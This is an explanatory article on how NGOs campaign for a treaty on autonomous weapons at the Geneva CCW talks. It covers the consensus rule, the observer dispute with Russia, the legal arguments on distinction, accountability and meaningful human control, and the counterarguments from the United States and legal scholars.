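# Civil society advocacy on autonomous weapons at the Geneva CCW meetings

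## The Geneva talks and the groups that campaign there

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) has pressed governments for a treaty on such weapons. Most of that work happens in Geneva, at meetings of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The groups have no vote there, but they draft texts, brief diplomats, speak when the chair gives them the floor and publish what governments say. In recent years they have also had to defend their right to speak.

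### The Convention and its consensus rule

Governments adopted the CCW in 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Most of its rules on weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two of the protocols to join.

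A new protocol normally starts with a mandate for a group of experts to negotiate on a given weapon. The parties agree on the mandate at an annual meeting or at the review conference held about every five years. The group drafts a text and sends it back to a meeting of the parties for adoption. Each government then decides whether to join, and the protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth government has consented. It binds only those that have consented, so a government that dislikes a protocol can stay out of it. Under the consensus rule, that government can also block its adoption.

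Consensus here means that a decision passes only if no party objects. The chair reads out a proposal, asks whether the meeting agrees, and declares it decided if nobody speaks. The parties apply the rule to their agenda and rules of procedure as well as to substance, so one government can hold up a meeting before discussion of weapons begins. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, the newsletter writer Magnus Løvold (2026) contrasts this with the many multilateral forums where a majority vote can settle such disputes.

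The attraction of the CCW is that the main military powers take part. Laura Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Brazil's delegation acknowledged this in November 2024, but said the powers' presence should not excuse "indefinite delays". As an example of the effect one objection can have, Varella notes that Russia blocked an agenda item on the incendiary weapons protocol at the 2021 review conference, and that three years later the parties still had no dedicated place to discuss it.

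### From expert meetings to the 2026 Review Conference

In 2013 the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on what CCW documents call "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Informal meetings were held in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running summary of the group's work, describes the GGE as open to all parties, states outside the treaty, international organisations and NGOs.

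The parties first agreed on general points. In 2019 they endorsed a set of guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They found it harder to agree on what to do next. The GGE's 2018 report listed four options, ranging from a treaty to no new measures, and the same four came up again in 2019. In 2021 the delegations could not even agree on how to describe their own discussions, so the report was issued with a chair's summary attached.

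The latest round of talks is based on a November 2023 mandate for the GGE to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or protocol that legally binds the states that join it, or it could be a declaration. Leaving this open allowed governments that disagreed about it to work on the same text. The group was to finish "preferably before the end of 2025" (United Nations, 2025) and report to the Seventh Review Conference.

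The GGE needed the extra year, and held its last two sessions under this mandate in March and in August and September 2026. Its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated successive drafts, known as the rolling text, in five sections called boxes. Box I describes the weapons, Box II sets out existing law, and Box III contains obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It gave experts two more years of talks, which *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, 2026) called a softened agreement. The conference left open whether the instrument will be binding.

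### Who campaigns, and how they divide the work

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of organisations and has a small staff of its own. At the talks it delivers statements on its members' behalf and hosts side events, briefings held in the UN building, usually during the lunch break. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three that the coalition organised around the 2026 GGE sessions. One launched a publication reviewing the GGE's work to date, another dealt with humanitarian and human rights concerns that the talks had left out, and the third brought in investors.

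Human Rights Watch supplies much of the legal argument, in reports it writes with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Article 36, a small British organisation, works on concepts and wording, and coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for the human involvement it thinks the law should require in each attack. The group is named after the provision of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915, monitors the meetings through its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will.

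Scientists also have their own groups. Academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and it brings expertise in robotics, philosophy and law. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, is best known for open letters from AI researchers.

Several of these groups are linked. Human Rights Watch, Article 36, WILPF and the robot arms control committee all helped found the Stop Killer Robots coalition. When several of them back the same proposal on the same afternoon, as Article 36, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots did over a General Assembly resolution in November 2024, they are expressing one coordinated position rather than several independent ones.

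The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began as a private Swiss association, but the Geneva Conventions give it wartime tasks, such as visiting prisoners of war, and governments treat it as a guardian of humanitarian law rather than as a pressure group. It is still only a non-voting observer in the CCW. It argues for new rules, and in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the middle of the Review Conference, it urged governments to act without delay so that people keep meaningful control over the use of force. It also filed one of the five working papers that UNODA lists for the 2026 GGE. An NGO called the Human Flag Association filed another. The coalition's best-known members filed none and put their effort that year into statements and side events.

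### The CCW Report

Staff of Reaching Critical Will write the CCW Report, which the programme publishes free as a PDF and by email. Ray Acheson wrote the January 2026 issue. Varella, the programme's coordinator, is a human rights lawyer who previously worked with NGOs in Brazil. Her work at WILPF includes advocacy, research and monitoring.

An issue on a full meeting typically opens with an editorial and then goes through the agenda by subject, naming the delegations on each side. The November 2024 issue covers the dispute over procedure, autonomous weapons, incendiary weapons, explosive weapons in towns, mines and gender, with a warning that the account is not exhaustive. It often lists many states by name, such as the fourteen that called the CCW the right, or the most appropriate, forum for autonomous weapons. The January 2026 issue, on an online consultation between the GGE chair and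 observers, is vaguer about who said what. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, attributes almost every remark to "some", "a few" or "one participant".

The programme's website also has an archive of statements and documents, filed by year and going back, with gaps, to 2006. For the 2024 annual meeting, it lists speakers in the order they spoke. The programme acknowledges that the archive is incomplete. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* covers the general exchange of views but not the negotiations over the text of outcome documents, where governments trade concessions. The UN's own record is also incomplete, because the UN posts a delegation's statement only if the delegation sends it in. The UN's automatic transcripts are useful but have no official status.

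The 11 March 2026 issue of *CCW Report* (Vol. 14, No. 2) combines record and advocacy. In it, Varella (2026) gives a precise account of the GGE's week. Delegations read through the whole rolling text from Monday to Wednesday, and on Wednesday night the chair handed out revisions to Boxes I, II and III. Delegations discussed the new Box I on Thursday morning and the new Box III from Thursday afternoon into Friday. Consultations on Tuesday and Thursday evenings were held without civil society. Varella also reports that the United States refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Such a short account of how the wording changed, and who changed it, is hard to find elsewhere.

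The same article argues for a treaty throughout. It tells delegations that it is "essential" to launch negotiations in November, and it spends three paragraphs on the dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models, which was not on the GGE's agenda. It quotes states that want stronger rules directly, but gives only one sentence to the objection that human control does not appear in existing law, followed immediately by a rebuttal from Pakistan. The editorial also says that over 40 states were ready to negotiate when the week began and over 70 when it ended, but does not list them. By contrast, Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, named the governments behind an earlier joint call, so readers could check. The CCW Report can be trusted on who proposed what and when, but it is sensible to look for a second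 source on how much support a position had and why its opponents disagreed.

### What observers may do, and the dispute over it

Observers include NGOs, states outside the treaty, UN bodies, the ICRC and the European Union. By long practice they sit in the plenary, submit papers and speak on each agenda item after the states have finished. They cannot vote or block a decision, and the chair can hold consultations without them. In January 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, met them online, separately from the parties, to hear their comments on the draft. Some asked for an explicit ban on systems that target people. Human Rights Watch had complained in 2024 about holding separate consultations, because observers then cannot respond to what governments say to each other.

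Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure governs all this, and each meeting has to confirm the rules before it can start. Russia has used that step since 2023, when its objection to observers forced the whole annual meeting into informal mode. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, the objection also pushed the negotiation of the outcome behind closed doors.

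In November 2024 Russia proposed detailed conditions for NGOs and other "non-governmental entities". They could attend the plenary and submit papers, but each could speak only once, in an informal segment after states had finished every substantive item, and only "in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia's delegates argued that Chapter 10 is vague and that observers had abused it. Varella names eleven states, including the United States, that rejected the conditions. Austria replied that any delegation can already raise a point of order against a speaker who strays. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so heavily. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) lists Russia as speaking six times on the issue before the entry "Informal mode".

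That phrase had practical effects. According to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024), the livestream stopped before any substantive discussion, so the public could no longer watch. The campaigners stayed in the room and spoke on the second and third days, but a separate meeting on the rolling text, held by in den Bosch, was open only to the parties. A year later the parties avoided the quarrel by cutting the meeting from three days to one, dropping the general debate and finishing in 31 minutes. That month Australia, on behalf of a group of states, filed a paper backing "the full participation of all observers".

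At the preparatory committee for the Review Conference in September 2026, Russia's delegate complained of "accusatory, politicized statements" by observers, according to the automatic transcript on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* page. The delegate argued that Chapter 10 gives observers no automatic right to speak in plenary, but said Russia does not oppose their participation, especially on technical questions. Russia did not block the rules for the three-day meeting, on the understanding that observers would keep to their specialities and accuse nobody.

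The truce broke down on 12 and 13 November, just before the Review Conference, when the annual meetings on explosive remnants of war and on mines both ended without adopting an agenda. Løvold, quoting the Russian delegation, reports its terms for observers. They would speak in a single segment at the end of the day and avoid politics, and the whole segment would stop if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. In Løvold's account, the main target was the European Union, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The complaint about politics therefore has some basis, but the rules would have applied equally to an NGO that wanted to talk about target recognition.

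Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Campaign publications tend to refer to observers' participation being blocked, which suggests exclusion, but the terms Russia stated before the conference were narrower and concerned when observers could speak and what they could say. Still, a speaking slot that any one party can cancel is a weak right, and a conference can keep its observers accredited while holding its main negotiations in meetings they cannot attend. Løvold's coverage describes the talks as going "off camera" after Monday's objection. There is less documentation of how much the campaigners could say and hear during the rest of that week than of the demand that started the dispute.

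## The campaigners' case for a treaty

Most of what the campaigners say in the Geneva meetings comes from reports by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic and from papers by Article 36. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue that autonomous weapons would violate the law or leave nobody accountable for violations. Article 36's papers discuss how much human control is enough.

### Distinction and proportionality

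The Human Rights Watch series began in November 2012 with the 50-page report "Losing Humanity". The accompanying press release, *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012), urged governments to ban in advance any weapon that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. Its main premise was that such weapons would inherently lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians.

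Some of those checks are legal. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, restates the argument and points out that fighters often hide who they are. To tell an active fighter from a civilian, or from someone trying to surrender, a soldier has to read intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is judged by what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, not by a formula. A small change in the facts can change the answer, so programmers would have to foresee an endless number of situations. Compassion is a check outside the law. Although Human Rights Watch accepts that a robot would not shoot out of fear or anger, a robot would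 also have no pity to make it hold back.

The two organisations infer from this that the weapons would kill civilians unlawfully, and they ask for a treaty and national laws that prohibit developing, producing or using them.

Much of this is a forecast about technology, and parts of it are out of date. In 2015 Human Rights Watch said machines "must be programmed in advance", which poorly describes systems that learn from data. Ten years later it wrote that the weapons could not be programmed "or trained" for every situation, and it qualified one claim about misreading threats with "at least at this point". The campaign's other arguments depend less on what machines cannot do.

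### Who would answer for an unlawful strike

Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon to attack enemy fighters near a village, and it kills a group of farmers instead. If a soldier had shot them deliberately, a court could convict the soldier. *Mind the Gap*, by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, considers who might be tried when the weapon does the killing.

Campaigners argue that an autonomous weapon cannot be held criminally responsible for the harm it causes. A crime requires a guilty mind as well as an act, international courts try only human beings, and punishing a machine would neither deter it nor satisfy the victims' families.

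The operator who switched the weapon on would be directly responsible only if they deployed it intending to commit a crime. An operator who expected it to attack fighters would have no such intention. Human Rights Watch accepts that someone who used the weapon to kill civilians could be convicted. Even then, the operator and the programmers could blame each other, and a prosecutor would have to prove whose instructions led to the deaths.

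The commander could be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, which punishes superiors who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Each of these requirements is hard to meet when the subordinate is a weapon. The weapon has committed no crime in the legal sense, because it has no intent. The commander may have had no warning before the first unlawful strike, and it is unclear whether that strike serves as a warning about only that machine or about every machine with the same software. The commander may also be unable to stop the next attack if the weapon acts too fast or communications fail. A weapon could therefore kill unlawfully several times before anyone had a duty to intervene.

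The programmer would also usually escape criminal punishment, because they neither intended the deaths nor knew the conditions around the village. A court might find a programmer or commander negligent if the error was foreseeable, but civil damages carry less condemnation than a criminal conviction.

The families' remaining option is to sue the manufacturer. Human Rights Watch examines this option under US law because it is unusually favourable to plaintiffs. A military contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. Contractors are also immune from claims over harm in wartime combat. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, US courts rejected claims against both the government and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon. Even without immunity, the families would have to prove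 that the weapon was defective. The farmers' deaths alone would not prove this, because the law of war permits some incidental civilian deaths and the weapon might have worked as designed.

Human Rights Watch also rejects compensation without proof of fault, because it would pay victims without punishing anyone, and again concludes that the weapons should be banned. It concedes, however, that the state using the weapon could be held responsible "relatively easily". The gap is in personal responsibility, so the argument will persuade only those who think state responsibility is not enough. The part about commanders also depends on treating the weapon as a kind of soldier. If it is treated as an ordinary weapon, personal responsibility depends on the state of mind of whoever launched it. Human Rights Watch replies that this person would still be unlikely to have foreseen the deaths.

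The campaign now usually makes the point more briefly. In its statement *Box V*, Stop Killer Robots told GGE delegates in March 2026 that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

### The Martens Clause

The previous two arguments apply specific legal rules, but in "Heed the Call", Human Rights Watch (2018) turned to the Martens Clause, a provision for cases that no specific rule covers. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. In its modern form, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The CCW's preamble includes a version of it.

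Human Rights Watch argues that the Martens Clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and that the weapons fail both of the clause's moral tests. The principles of humanity require respect for human life and dignity, it says, but a machine cannot feel compassion or understand what a death means. Even a weapon that protected civilians well would, in its view, reduce its targets to objects. For the second test, public conscience, it cites opinion surveys, statements by experts and religious leaders, and its count of 26 states that supported a ban by July 2018. It asked the CCW parties to agree in November 2018 to negotiate a protocol prohibiting the weapons, and to finish by the end of 2019.

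Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the Martens Clause has. Some read it as a reminder that customary law still applies to matters treaties don't cover, some as a source of law in its own right, and the jurist Antonio Cassese read it as a guide to interpreting other rules. Human Rights Watch objects that the narrowest reading makes the words on humanity and conscience redundant, but it falls back on the modest claim that states should at least take these factors into account. That gives states a reason to write new law but does not establish that the weapons are already illegal. The clause featured in the negotiations on the CCW ban on blinding lasers, which was adopted before the weapons had come into use, and this makes the ban Human Rights Watch's best precedent.

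The evidence of public conscience is uneven. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) cites an early survey in which 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed autonomous weapons, which is a majority but hardly a consensus. Human Rights Watch also counts the near-universal support for human control at the April 2018 talks as support for something equivalent to a ban, although governments can favour human control and still oppose a treaty.

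### The scientists' letters

Human Rights Watch considers experts' open letters better evidence of conscience than surveys, because the signatories have studied the issue in more depth. The letters make different claims and address different audiences.

In October 2013, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control released the earliest of the experts' appeals. According to Scoop (2013), a New Zealand news site, 272 engineers, AI experts, roboticists and others from 37 countries endorsed it. They called for a ban on weapons that decide to use violent force without any human control. They saw no scientific evidence that machines would soon be able to identify targets accurately or judge proportionality. The appeal was not addressed to the CCW, but it came out a month before the CCW's parties agreed to hold their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons.

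In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a letter from AI and robotics researchers. Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They mainly feared an arms race in weapons that would be cheap, easy to mass-produce and feasible within years. The letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" but did not address the CCW. Article 36 (2016) lists the letter among the uses of its phrase "meaningful human control". The 2013 and 2015 letters support the same policy for different reasons. The 2013 signatories doubted that the machines would work well enough, while those of 2015 worried that they would work well and spread, so better technology weakens the 2013 argument and strengthens the 2015 one.

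The August 2017 letter was addressed to the CCW. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organised it, and 116 founders and heads of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed it, again including Musk. They regretted that the GGE's first meeting, due that month, had been cancelled because some states had not paid their contributions. They urged the CCW's parties to prevent an arms race and protect civilians from misuse of the weapons, but did not use the word "ban".

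In early 2026 Anthropic made a similar objection in its dispute with the US government. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the company said it drew a red line at weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk". He quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products. Human Rights Watch used the dispute, which took place outside the CCW, to argue that US policy was moving away from human judgement.

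### Human rights outside war

The CCW deals with armed conflict, but police forces could use autonomous weapons too. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Human Rights Watch again wrote with the Harvard clinic, starts from this point. It argues that the weapons would infringe six of the rights and principles in human rights law, which applies in peace as well as war.

The argument rests mainly on the right to life. Outside armed conflict, the police may use lethal force only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A machine could misread a frightened person as a threat, and could not talk to that person to calm things down. For the same reasons, it would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones, and the mere threat of its use could keep people from demonstrating. Biased training data could lead to discrimination. Developing the systems would probably require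 mass surveillance, which violates privacy. The accountability gap described in 2015 would also undermine the right to a remedy.

The sixth objection, dignity, differs from the others because no technical improvement would resolve it. The organisations argue that the machine kills based on data about a person, without understanding what a life is worth. They accept that soldiers and police officers also violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but reply that people can respect those rights and face the consequences when they do not.

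The report asks states to negotiate a treaty covering both war and policing, in a forum that decides by vote. Human Rights Watch and the clinic distributed it at a General Assembly meeting in New York in May 2025. At least two dozen states outside the CCW attended, according to Human Rights Watch's press release from the meeting, *UN* (2025).

### What meaningful human control requires

Article 36 developed its idea in response to British policy. In 2013 a UK minister promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper, which described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and potentially legal. If both statements were British policy, the promise of "human control" ruled out very little.

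In its 2016 paper, Article 36 based its call for "meaningful" human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. Article 36 concluded that some human control is necessary and that it has to be substantial. The word "meaningful" expresses this requirement but does not specify how much control is enough.

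Article 36 then lists four elements that increase control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand how it works.
- The users have accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon, and the place where it will operate.
- A person makes a timely judgement and activates the weapon, and there is some way to intervene in time.
- Those who launch the attack, and those who build and maintain the system, are accountable.

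International humanitarian law requires certain judgements for each individual "attack". The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. The campaign group Article 36 infers that a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. This does not depend on how capable the machine is, since even a very accurate one is not a subject of the law. Article 36 therefore warns diplomats against calling machines "agents". *Mind the Gap* compares them to soldiers, which is hard to reconcile with this warning.

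Article 36's 2013 memo to CCW delegates explains a commander's control over a weapon using an existing example, an artillery shell with sensors. A commander chooses a target area and fires. The shell searches that area for anything that matches a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. A tractor or a school bus might also match. Article 36 explains that the commander's control comes from the limits on the search. If the area is small and the time is short, the commander can know what else is there, weigh the risk to civilians and call off the attack if necessary.

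If the same sensor is on an aircraft that circles a district all day, the profile does not change, but vehicles come and go and the commander's information gets old. Article 36 concludes that, for surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer time always means less control. A large patch of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small area on land. An attack may also include several targets. Article 36 fears that armies will stretch the word "attack" until one approval covers a whole operation.

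The phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify how large an area, or how long a time, is too much. Critics call it vague, and Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "effective" control would leave the same question open. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016), a related paper funded by the Future of Life Institute, treats design and training before an attack, and accountability after it, as part of human control. Roff and Moyes also accept that where to draw the line is a political decision. Their version leaves a good deal of room, since "timely" intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the one intervening might be another system.

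Human Rights Watch adopted the concept of meaningful human control. Its *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) quotes Article 36's summary of the idea: control over when, where and how weapons are used, against what or whom, and with what effects.

### From a ban to a two-tier treaty

Human Rights Watch at first opposed regulation. Some scholars had suggested allowing autonomous weapons in places without civilians, and in 2015 Human Rights Watch responded with the example of cluster munitions. Defenders of those weapons had said they could be fired lawfully at an isolated target in the desert, but even generally responsible armies went on to use them widely in populated areas. Human Rights Watch argued that limits on autonomous weapons would fail in the same way and that repressive governments would ignore them.

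In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), Article 36 asked for a duty to keep meaningful human control over each attack. This duty would itself prohibit any weapon operating without such control. By 2018 this position had converged with the call for a ban. Bonnie Docherty, who speaks for Human Rights Watch at the talks, told an audience that requiring such control was "effectively the same" as prohibiting weapons that lack it (Docherty, *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, 2018).

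In November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots proposed a treaty in a paper drafted by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* describes a treaty that would cover a broad range of systems and combine prohibitions with positive obligations (things states must do). This became the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

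The coalition still wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons", which Human Rights Watch had already defined in 2015 as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It added a set of rules for other autonomous weapons. The 2025 version of these rules, from Human Rights Watch and the clinic, would require operators to understand the system, the system to be predictable and open to intervention, and states to limit its targets, area and time of operation.

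In addition to its rules on control, the 2025 version prohibits autonomous weapons from targeting people, even when a commander meets all of Article 36's conditions. Such a weapon would recognise a person through a profile based on, for example, weight, heat or sound. Human Rights Watch calls this "digital dehumanization" and considers it an affront to dignity and a likely source of discrimination.

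### What the campaign asked for in 2026

The GGE's draft followed the two-tier structure but did not include this prohibition. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch told the chair that the prohibitions in Box III mostly repeated existing law. It asked him to add a ban on systems that target people, and an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. For the second ban, it would also accept the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

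In August, Stop Killer Robots set out its demands for the Review Conference in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The coalition wanted governments to protect the GGE text from cuts and use it as the basis for negotiating a binding protocol. It considered one year long enough for the negotiations and said further discussion would not be enough. It also said the negotiations would have to address the ban on anti-personnel systems.

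It also offered a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must then ask all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agree, a negotiating conference follows, which is also open to states outside the treaty. By the coalition's count, 66 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. That would be just enough for a majority, but a government that likes the text might not want to use Article 8 over the objections of the major military powers. The coalition itself did not insist on this route, and told states that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum.

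On 1 September Docherty narrowed the immediate request further, urging delegates in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. She singled out the paragraph on human control and judgement, which included the ability to deactivate a weapon and limits on targets, area and time. The draft still lacked the ban on targeting people and a reference to human rights law, but she said those changes "can wait for negotiations".

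## The case against a new treaty

Governments that oppose a treaty accept that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but argue that states need no further law. Reuters journalist Olivia Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, named Russia and the United States among those taking this view in March. In September, Le Poidevin reported that India and Turkey shared it, and that the United States wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. Much of the detailed argument is older and comes from two US working papers of 2018 and American legal scholars' replies to the first campaign for a ban.

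### Existing law and weapons reviews

Early in 2013 Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College writing in his own name, published a long reply to Human Rights Watch's "Losing Humanity". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), he accused the organization of confusing whether the law prohibits a weapon altogether, as it does biological weapons, with whether it prohibits a particular use of a lawful weapon, such as shooting a civilian with a rifle. The law prohibits a weapon altogether if it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, or if its effects spread out of control. A weapon that picks its own targets need not meet any of these conditions.

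Schmitt argues that even a system that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier can be lawful in some places. An army could use it against tanks in a remote desert, or a navy could use it far from shipping lanes. He compares it to the Scud missiles Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, which were too inaccurate to use lawfully against cities but could lawfully be used against troops in the open. He says a system meant for cities would have to distinguish fighters from civilians, and one meant for empty areas would need a limit on its range or running time to keep it there. He adds that if autonomous weapons could never meet the legal standards, customary law would already make them illegal without a treaty.

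Human Rights Watch uses the example of cluster munitions to counter this kind of argument. Schmitt shows that the law can separate lawful from unlawful uses, but not that armies would respect the distinction, and he concedes that the unlawful use of lawful weapons is "far from rare".

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman proposed that governments rely on national weapons reviews and gradually develop shared standards for them. A review would establish what a system can do and where armed forces may use it, so lawyers might approve it for undersea warfare and reject it for street fighting. As evidence that reviews can stop a weapon, they say that US Defense Department lawyers rejected blinding laser weapons in the 1990s. The example also supports the case for a new treaty, because advocates see the CCW's ban on those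 weapons as a precedent.

Stop Killer Robots supports weapons reviews. It told the GGE in March 2026 that Article 36 of the 1977 protocol already requires them, and asked for the draft's section on reviews to become binding. But several military powers, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined that protocol. Anderson and Waxman think the United States very likely accepts the review duty as customary law. Turkey was more guarded. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the GGE's closing session in September, its delegate said that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations, and that Turkey's acceptance of the draft did not mean it recognised the wording as settled custom. That weakens the claim that existing law is enough, because a government can make it without accepting a general duty to carry out reviews. Published reviews would be the best evidence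 of whether existing law is enough, especially any that had kept an autonomous weapon out of service. Anderson and Waxman themselves urge Washington to resist its habit of secrecy about military technology.

Anderson and Waxman also describe a weapon that reviews in responsible countries would not stop. Somebody, perhaps in China or Russia, might sell a system for urban fighting that shoots at anything that is firing and cannot take account of nearby civilians. Such a weapon would be easier to build than a lawful one. Anderson and Waxman would counter it with technical defences and international norms. A treaty would not bind a seller who stayed outside it either, although it would give other governments an agreed rule to cite.

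The objection that a treaty is premature has held up less well. Schmitt wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board". Anderson (2017) asked why governments felt such urgency about hypothetical weapons when there was little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which already existed and were spreading. By 2026 autonomous drones had become an important part of the war in Ukraine, as Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *Beyond Killer Robots*. Anderson and Waxman had in any case rejected a wait-and-see policy, because designs and expectations are harder to change once settled.

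The argument about distinction is still current. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in *Texas National Security Review* in December 2025, makes a version of it, arguing that critics misunderstand the rule, define autonomous weapons too broadly and overlook how militaries are actually developing them.

### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

In *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the April 2018 GGE session, the United States set out five ways in which autonomy could reduce civilian harm:

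- Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves when they no longer serve their purpose.
- Software could search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians they had missed.
- Better modelling could predict the damage from a strike and help planners choose the weapon, aim point and angle.
- Weapons that find and track targets automatically could hit more accurately, with fewer rounds and smaller warheads.
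- Robots and automatic defences could keep soldiers out of immediate danger, so that they had less need to fire back at once.

Its best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked with hundreds of bombs over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper concludes that states should encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it. Israel likewise wrote in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that autonomous weapons may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

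Many of the US examples are not the kind of autonomous weapon that the GGE disagrees about. A person chooses the target of a laser-guided bomb, and an army could use video analysis or damage estimates with weapons that soldiers aim themselves. The closest cases are a bomb whose submunitions search for tanks and armoured vehicles, and a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Neither is meant to pick out individual people. The paper makes a good case against restricting military software in general, but a much weaker one for allowing a weapon that decides which person in a street is a fighter.

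Schmitt compares machines with real soldiers. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. When the USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Schmitt also answers the claim that compassion restrains soldiers by pointing to Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur, where human emotion had the opposite effect. These cases show that a person in the loop is no guarantee against mistakes or atrocities, but not that a machine would have done better, since a correct altitude reading falls far short of recognising a civilian airliner.

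Anderson and Waxman accepted in 2013 that engineers were a long way from building a machine that could judge whether an attack near civilians was proportionate. They thought the first systems could avoid the problem by following rules stricter than the law, such as never firing without an operator's approval when anyone is within a set distance of the target. Such a weapon might also comply with the campaign's proposed ban on targeting people, so the two sides disagree less about weapons of this kind than their slogans suggest.

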